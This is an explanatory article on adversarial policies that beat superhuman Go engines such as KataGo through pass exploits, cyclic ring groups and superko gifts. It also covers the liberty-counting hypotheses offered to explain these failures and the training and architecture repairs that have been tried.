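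The adversary secures a small corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo evaluates its position as winning and passes. The adversary also passes, which ends the game. The match used Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for programs in which the players do not discuss which stones are dead. KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, unless the area is provably safe, while the adversary gets points for its whole corner.

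In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last ordinary move that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

Some people objected that KataGo was just following a human convention, since a human player would also pass there and expect the opponent to concede the dead stones. KataGo has settings for playing that way, but the team had switched them off. Passing was a blunder under the rules used in these games. KataGo had trained on those rules, and it receives the rules in force as an input.

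Still, a very short search removes the error, so it does not meet the definition of a blind spot in the complete engine. The adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo searched eight visits, and to zero at 32 or more. Without search, KataGo is only about as strong as a weak professional. Even a program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against this version.

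A network can learn to judge such endings if it has played them. The adversary's own network, much smaller than KataGo's, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning these games, and the adversary won 98.8% of them.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. They trained another one from scratch, and it found a different way to win:

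| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search, passing restricted | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, passing restricted | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, ordinary KataGo | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, ordinary KataGo | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, ordinary KataGo | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. KataGo still lost most of the 50 games played at that setting, though with so few games its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. To finish in a reasonable time, the team ran the search on 1,024 threads at once, which slightly weakens a search of a given size.

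Training the strongest adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team's plain-language summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), reports on an earlier version that won 94 of 100 games and used 8%. This is a lot of computation for an attack, but the adversary needed only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Much of the computation went into running KataGo's long searches.

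A strong player on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move, which the analyst thought even someone with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring.

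In most games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until very late, then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly.

About 40% of the way through its training, before it discovered rings, the adversary used another method to beat KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties and left many of its own stones in atari around that group. KataGo often lost everything by filling one of its last two liberties to connect two groups. This resembles the errors with large groups that Leela Zero's users had collected by hand in issue 877. The attack almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. After moving on to rings, the adversary learned late in its training to induce KataGo's decisive mistake more moves before the capture.

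That delay matters because more search helps when the capture is near. For an older version of the adversary, the team found ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits.

The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the older version against shorter searches. The team also had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, using a billion visits for each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

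These errors meet every condition for a blind spot. The capture of the ring shows which evaluation was correct, KataGo misjudges the position with high confidence even after very large searches, and the same kind of group causes the error in many games. The errors are also an exploit, because the adversary reaches such positions from an empty board and wins.

### An adversary that loses to beginners

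The adversary plays Go very badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team then ran it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to beginners. If it were better at Go than KataGo, it would beat beginners too, so its wins must come from errors particular to KataGo and programs like it.

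Without further training, the adversary also played two other engines, both at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would normally win none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Players who studied its games noticed that it often gives away a winning position several times, because KataGo seldom takes advantage. A different engine might happen to find the right reply.

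So the low rates do not show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better. Both engines made very large errors in Wu's tests on set-up positions, which suggests that they do not.

### Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand

Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. The plan has four parts:

1. Build a small group in an area where the engine will want to surround it.
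2. Let the engine's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Enclose the ring loosely from outside, and make its capture certain before the engine defends.
4. Meanwhile, keep enough territory elsewhere that capturing the ring wins the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

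In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 122, white stones enclosed KataGo's ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

Other people have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one member mentions that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported success with the attack about two months earlier.

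We learn more about the engines from these results than from the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero. A person cannot memorise a million games or calculate KataGo's move probabilities, so Pelrine must have learned a general idea from the adversary. The idea worked in different parts of the board, against different engines and from very different starting positions.

### Why a ring might confuse the network

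Wu has proposed an explanation based on how a convolutional network passes information from neighbour to neighbour. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could let each stone pass a running total to the next one. Suppose lᵢ is the number of liberties next to stone i, and mᵢ(t) is the total that stone i passes on in one direction after t steps. Then

mᵢ(t) = lᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t − 1)

Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it has just received. On a chain with two ends, the total stops growing once it includes every stone back to the end. A stone in the middle gets the right answer by adding the totals from its two sides to its own liberties. The method also works on a group with branches, because only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty is counted once.

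On a ring, the total never reaches an end. Take 16 black stones around a white group, with three liberties in all, each touching a different stone. A stone with no liberty of its own would arrive at these counts:

| Steps | 16 stones in a line | 16 stones in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 |
| 48 | 3 | 18 |

After 16 steps, each liberty has been counted once from each direction, and every further lap counts it twice more. White needs only three moves to capture the ring, but the network evaluates it as very hard to capture and does not defend it. The same error could affect eyes. If information about one eye reaches a stone from both sides, it may be counted as two eyes, which is enough for the network to evaluate the group as alive.

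A real network would not be this regular, because it learns each layer's calculation separately. To count correctly, it would have to track which liberties it had already counted, as a program does when it marks the stones it has visited. That is harder to learn and rarely useful. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape.

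Edited positions give the best evidence that KataGo's error depends on the closed loop, not on the surrounded stones or the complexity of the fight. Wu broke the ring by having black and white stones cross diagonally, so that the black stones were no longer connected but the inner group still could not escape, and KataGo stopped misjudging the position. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or inside, next to the enclosed group.

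Wang and colleagues made an even smaller change, swapping the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The swap broke the ring but left every group's liberties and the best next moves unchanged, and it shifted the score by at most one point. KataGo's evaluation nevertheless changed dramatically, and a few channels in the 26th layer of its network differed strongly between the two boards. Those channels showed nothing unusual when the researchers made a similar swap in a ring that was already broken.

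Matched pairs like these can separate a missing rule from other causes. They show clearly what triggers the error, but not that the network counts in laps. RobertJasiek asked Wu how anyone could know what a network had generalised without taking it apart. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!", and said the idea rested on some direct inspection and a good deal of inference from the outside. Part of that inference came from small networks Wu had trained years earlier, in which information about an eye spread only a limited distance along a group. Beyond that distance, the network no longer predicted that the group's stones were safe. Elsewhere Wu put the chance that the explanation is broadly right at more than 70%.

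Because of a later result, this explanation can no longer depend on convolution alone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's project website, reports that a Go engine built on a transformer, which connects distant points directly, is also vulnerable, and concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might do better or worse. The transformer engine could still double-count in some other way, since rings are just as rare in its training.

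### What players already knew

Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness with rings through their 2022 adversary and learned only afterwards that others knew of it. Wu recalls that someone first found it in "like 2020 or 2021", which is also when Wu tested the other engines, so people had seen engines misjudge rings at least a year before the adversary. But nobody is known to have turned the error into a way of winning whole games, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players used it every day.

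dhu163 (2021), in *a rare katago l&d issue*, posted another position in which KataGo misjudged whether a group was alive. Nothing shows that it involved a ring. Wu's answer fits the later attack well, though. If a network's first judgement is wrong, Wu wrote, search is surprisingly poor at correcting it, whereas people adjust their judgement during a game after reading out a few variations.

A hand-built example also helped start the project. Michael Dennis, a member of the team, composed a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two of the columns, Black connects them at once. Otherwise, Black connects any two that are still apart. Once all the columns are connected, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that the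 rule is hard for KataGo to follow over many moves without a mistake.

They also compared the cyclic weakness with older ones, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. They thought only the cyclic weakness could be exploited to win consistently against very long searches without following an exact sequence of moves. KataGo already had specific protection against ladders, missed captures and the Flying Dagger. Its network receives ladder information and liberty counts as inputs, and it trained on a large collection of Flying Dagger variations.

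The comparison also includes mirror Go, an old trick in which a player copies every move on the opposite side of the board. Engines do not normally train against it, but over a long game an ordinary good move usually happens to break the symmetry. A simple program that played this way therefore won only very occasionally against KataGo playing with the passing restriction and without search.

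## How the weaknesses were repaired and which repairs held

Developers have tried to repair many of these weaknesses by writing rules into the engine, adding training positions or changing the design of the network. A repaired engine should judge new positions of the same kind correctly if it has learned a general rule, but should keep failing on them if it has learned only the examples used in the repair.

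### The ladder input

KataGo's network receives information about ladders as input, so it does not have to work out every ladder by itself. Its main input consists of 18 grids with one value for each point on the board, and Wu used four of them for ladders. Three mark the stones that a player can capture in a ladder, with one grid each for the current board, the board one turn earlier and the board two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that catch an opposing group in a ladder.

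Ordinary program code fills in these grids before the network runs. It plays out the chase to check whether repeated ataris lead to capture, so a ladder breaker in the far corner is no harder to detect than a nearby one. The engine repeats this for every position the network evaluates, so the search does not have to solve the same ladder again in each variation. The network can also use the grids for earlier turns to detect that the last move changed a ladder's outcome.

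Wu tested the ladder information only together with the rest of KataGo's Go-specific help, which includes liberty counts, areas that are safe from capture and two shortcuts for ending games, so the experiment does not show how much ladders contributed. Without any of this help, a two-day training run produced a network 161 Elo points weaker, and reaching that strength took about 1.55 times as much training as with it.

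The input covers only ladders that exist in the position the network is evaluating. If a ladder arises several moves later, the search has to reach that position before the input can include it. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), a forum post, describes a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo chose a move that depended on a later ladder working, and the ladder failed. The highest-rated 40-block network of the time still recommended the move after more than 500,000 visits.

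The final network of KataGo's previous training run had no trouble with the same position. More training had therefore made the engine worse here, although both networks received the ladder input. Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". He said he would see whether the position was useful for training. The ladder input had not removed all such errors, though one position isn't enough to tell how common they were.

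### Exact rules for fortresses and living groups

Fortresses have no procedure as simple as the one for ladders. Crystal, the Stockfish version with fortress detection, hardly did better than Stockfish 15 on the Penrose set, and its wider search may explain even that small gain.

Exact rules have worked better for a narrower problem in Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a program that proves whether a group can live. The program combines a small network with a search that ends a line of play only when the rules determine whether the group lives.

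The program also works out which part of the board each proof depends on and stores the pattern of stones there. When the same pattern appears in another variation, the program reuses the proof, whatever stones are on the rest of the board.

Shih and colleagues gave the program five minutes for each of 106 problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun. It solved 83, while a version that could reuse a result only if the whole board matched solved 68. In one problem, reusing patterns cut the search from 373,086 positions to 12,566.

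The program's network still misjudged rare shapes. In one problem, Black must let White capture several stones and then play on the points where those stones had been. At one stage, the network gave White a value of 0.99, almost a certain win, although Black wins. The search gradually corrected this and found the proof. Shih and colleagues suspect that the network had seen too few such shapes and suggest adding more to its training. The proofs do not depend on the network's judgement, but the program solves only local problems in which someone has specified which stones must live.

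### Training on a known sequence or problem

To fix KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, the complicated corner sequence that several engines misplayed, Wu added hand-made positions from it to the engine's training. The team that trained the adversary later built a Go engine without these positions in its training, and the weakness came back. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, describes two games between this engine and Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. Li opened the first with the Flying Dagger, and the engine made three mistakes between moves 34 and 38 and lost. In the second, Li agreed to avoid the sequence, and the engine won by four points.

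Two games are little evidence, and the engine was weaker than KataGo. But the games are consistent with KataGo having learned the sequence from the added positions rather than from a better general understanding of corner fights. Learning from added positions is enough for a standard opening, because the opening starts from the same shape each time and training can cover the branches that strong players are likely to choose.

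Wu had tried a more ambitious version of this in 2019. A post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, describes training KataGo on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Its variations include races between huge groups in which a single liberty decides the result, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Earlier engines missed most of the key ideas.

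KataGo trained on the problem for a week, starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem or from positions in its known variations, and the rest were ordinary games, to preserve its general strength. The training supplied no correct moves or evaluations. Wu also adjusted the extra points for White so that each starting position was roughly even by KataGo's estimate. The engine had to play for the exact score, because losing even one point could lose the game.

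By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves people had found, including one so strange that it appeared only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves, which changed the likely result from a three-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points. Its evaluation was still far off in a few lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

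The week of training used the same hardware as the 19-day run that produced the original network. Learning a single problem therefore took more than a third as much computing time as learning the whole game to a superhuman level. Wu ends the post by asking whether a more general method could fix the weaknesses in large fights and unusual shapes, which KataGo had "dodged" for this problem only. He did not report testing the network on other composed problems, so the experiment does not show whether the training helped with them.

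### Rings in the training games

In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began using hand-written positions with cyclic groups to start 0.08% of its self-play games. Wu based the positions on the original adversary's games. Players online then found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

After two months, Wu reported that the network's judgments of many of these positions had changed dramatically. It was still improving, although some kinds of ring fight seemed harder to learn than others. The large effect of such a small share of games supports his view that dangerous rings had been extremely rare before.

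Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result. The original adversary no longer won any games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. They then continued training the adversary against the new networks, and it started winning again with slightly different rings:

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Wins for the retrained cyclic adversary |
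|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each row with a new network date uses a new version of the adversary. Before the May 2024 test, Wu had added positions from the adversary that beat the December network. The next adversary won by making the rings larger and more elongated.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, goes through one of these games. The adversary opened widely towards the centre and finished the inner group by move 63. It began to enclose KataGo's surrounding stones in earnest around move 129. At move 198, KataGo completed the ring and lost its last chance to save it. The adversary captured the ring at move 233.

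The added positions made the attack harder for a person. Pelrine, who had beaten an earlier KataGo almost every time, learned the first of the new cyclic attacks and failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the winning game, Pelrine threatened to cut off and capture a part of KataGo's ring that was valuable on its own. The capture also removed liberties from the remaining stones. KataGo calculated that connecting would lose everything, but after the capture it missed its last chance to save the ring.

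The attack with larger rings was easier to learn. Pelrine beat the same network on the third attempt, although it was now using 4,096 visits per move.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that rings also break a common rule about eyes. Under this rule, an eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. The opponent can cut off some of the stones around a false eye and force the owner to fill it in. In a ring, those stones may be connected the long way round, so the opponent can't cut them off. Two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive, a shape that Go players call a two-headed dragon.

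People also find this confusing at first, but Wu says they usually understand it after a few examples. Networks seem to need examples of most combinations of a ring fight's features, such as the size of the eyes, the number of shared and outside liberties, the number of groups involved, and whether there is a ko. Even ten such features with only two possibilities each would make 1,024 combinations.

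### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. They took an early version of the adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of stones. A typical case goes like this:

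1. KataGo has a single stone next to an apparently dead group of the adversary's. It adds a second stone beside the first, although this gains nothing.
2. The adversary captures both stones with one move.
3. KataGo wants to capture the stone that took them. But this would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added its second stone, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary makes a second eye, and its dead group comes to life.

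KataGo can escape if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, because the exchange changes the board and makes the recapture legal. The adversary therefore has to leave KataGo few such threats.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when losing them was still harmless. By move 344 the adversary had prepared an eye at the top, and the same offer revived one of its groups. KataGo was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

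The network had trained with superko, and its input includes the rule in force and a grid of the moves that rule currently forbids. But when KataGo gives away the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the grid does not mark it. As with ladders, exact information about the current board does not ensure that the network can predict what happens next.

Wu also found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network generalises too far from similar shapes in ordinary games, where the gift does no harm. Since the rule decides the result in these positions, the unchanged outputs are good evidence of a gap in the network itself.

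The gap matters less in the complete engine because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the errors with rings. Pelrine reproduced the attack only against KataGo at one visit. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training by hand, but kept them a small share of the total. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair, with up to nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, they first trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which was its opponent in 18% of the games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

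With each defence, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it stayed strong against all the earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent otherwise played Go very badly.

Each new adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. The last one tended to use a very small inner group and won 42% of its games against the final KataGo, even at 65,536 visits per move. These differences affected how well KataGo defended, but according to Tseng and colleagues, people find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

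To test the final defence against an attacker that had taken no part in the rounds, the researchers trained a separate adversary from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. That version had not yet learned to use rings, but the new adversary rediscovered them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo.

At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games, and further training did not help it. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that setting, so the nine rounds had made the engine harder to attack. Finding the attacks in those rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited how many kinds of ring KataGo could train on.

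### Networks that connect distant points

Ladders and rings cover large parts of the board, so a transformer, which connects distant points directly, might handle them better than a convolutional network. Ju and colleagues tested a design called ResTNet that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. On a 9-by-9 board, the best mixture won 61% of its games against a group of KataGo networks. A network with only convolutional blocks won 55%, and one with only transformer blocks won 40%.

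For the full-sized board, they trained two ten-block networks to imitate a million games by strong amateurs. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks. The second did much better on both kinds of pattern:

| Test | Convolutional | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Mean squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
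| Games lost to the cyclic attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |

For the ladder test, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the fleeing group would escape. They tested it on 166,500 ladders from human games, half of them successful escapes. They counted an answer as wrong if it was not confident enough, so the convolutional network's 59% does not mean it was only slightly better than chance. The result shows that the mixed network contained more usable information about ladders, but not that it used that information when choosing moves. The mixed network still got one ladder in five wrong, far too many for a network that had learned to read ladders in general.

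The mixed network's error of 1.07 on rings is a large improvement on 2.58, but it is no better than always answering "undecided". For each stone, the network predicts a value from −1 to 1 for who will own that point at the end. The true value is either −1 or 1, so always answering 0 would give an error of exactly 1. The mixed network could still be right more often than not, because a few confident mistakes raise the error a lot.

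In the last test, the original adversary played 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It had trained against KataGo, not against either of these networks. Such a test can miss weaknesses that an adversary trained against the network itself would find, as Tseng and colleagues' results show. They trained a 16-layer transformer engine entirely through self-play, and the original adversary, starting from an empty board, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After more training against this engine, the adversary won 78% of its games, with the engine searching 65,536 visits.

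The transformer engine was about as strong as the top professionals at 32,768 visits, so general weakness at Go does not explain its losses. Pelrine also beat it by hand with a cyclic attack. It misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where no two points are far apart. Replacing the convolutional design therefore did not remove the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

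KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. The first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and in late August its training run began using them to generate self-play games. The KataGo training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks, and says that fixing some training problems should improve them further. The site gives no results for ladders or cyclic groups.

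*Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, mentions "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but includes no test figures. The new networks may well judge rings better than Tseng and colleagues' engine did. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out whether they are safe from the cyclic attack.

### Whether the engines learned a rule

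KataGo's program code contains the rule for reading ladders and gives the network the same kind of answer for a ladder of any length. The network only has to learn how to use that answer, so KataGo's success with ladders is not evidence that its network learned to read them.

The evidence on rings is harder to interpret. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, yet a new adversary could beat a network with this training in more than half of their games. These can both be true. For example, if KataGo has learned 990 of 1,000 kinds of ring fight, a random sample would show an error rate of 1%. But the adversary needs only one of the other ten that it can reach from an empty board, and it can then aim for that kind of position in every game.

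An adversary's win rate is therefore a poor measure of how many errors remain, but it does show that the repair left gaps that a complete rule for rings would have closed. KataGo has learned many cases rather than such a rule. The smaller AlphaZero did much the same, since it failed on one family of chess fortresses after training on another.

An engine could count a ring's liberties correctly and still lose the fight by misjudging an eye or a ko, as professionals sometimes do in ordinary races between groups. This may explain some of the losses, but it is a weaker explanation for those that any amateur who knows the trick could have avoided, especially after a search of 65,536 visits.

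A contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had hoped that engines could learn such weaknesses one at a time until no obvious ones were left. The network would need only a rough idea of each concept, and the search would work out the rest. This worked fairly well against the gift attack and the separate adversary in the nine-round experiment, both of which did much worse against longer searches, but it did not work against the larger rings.

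The single-stone swap that exposed the original error would test the repaired networks more directly. Researchers could break rings of sizes and shapes that were not in the training positions by changing one stone in each, then compare the network's evaluations before and after. If the network had learned to count correctly, its evaluation should barely change when the swap leaves the true score almost the same, whatever the size of the ring.
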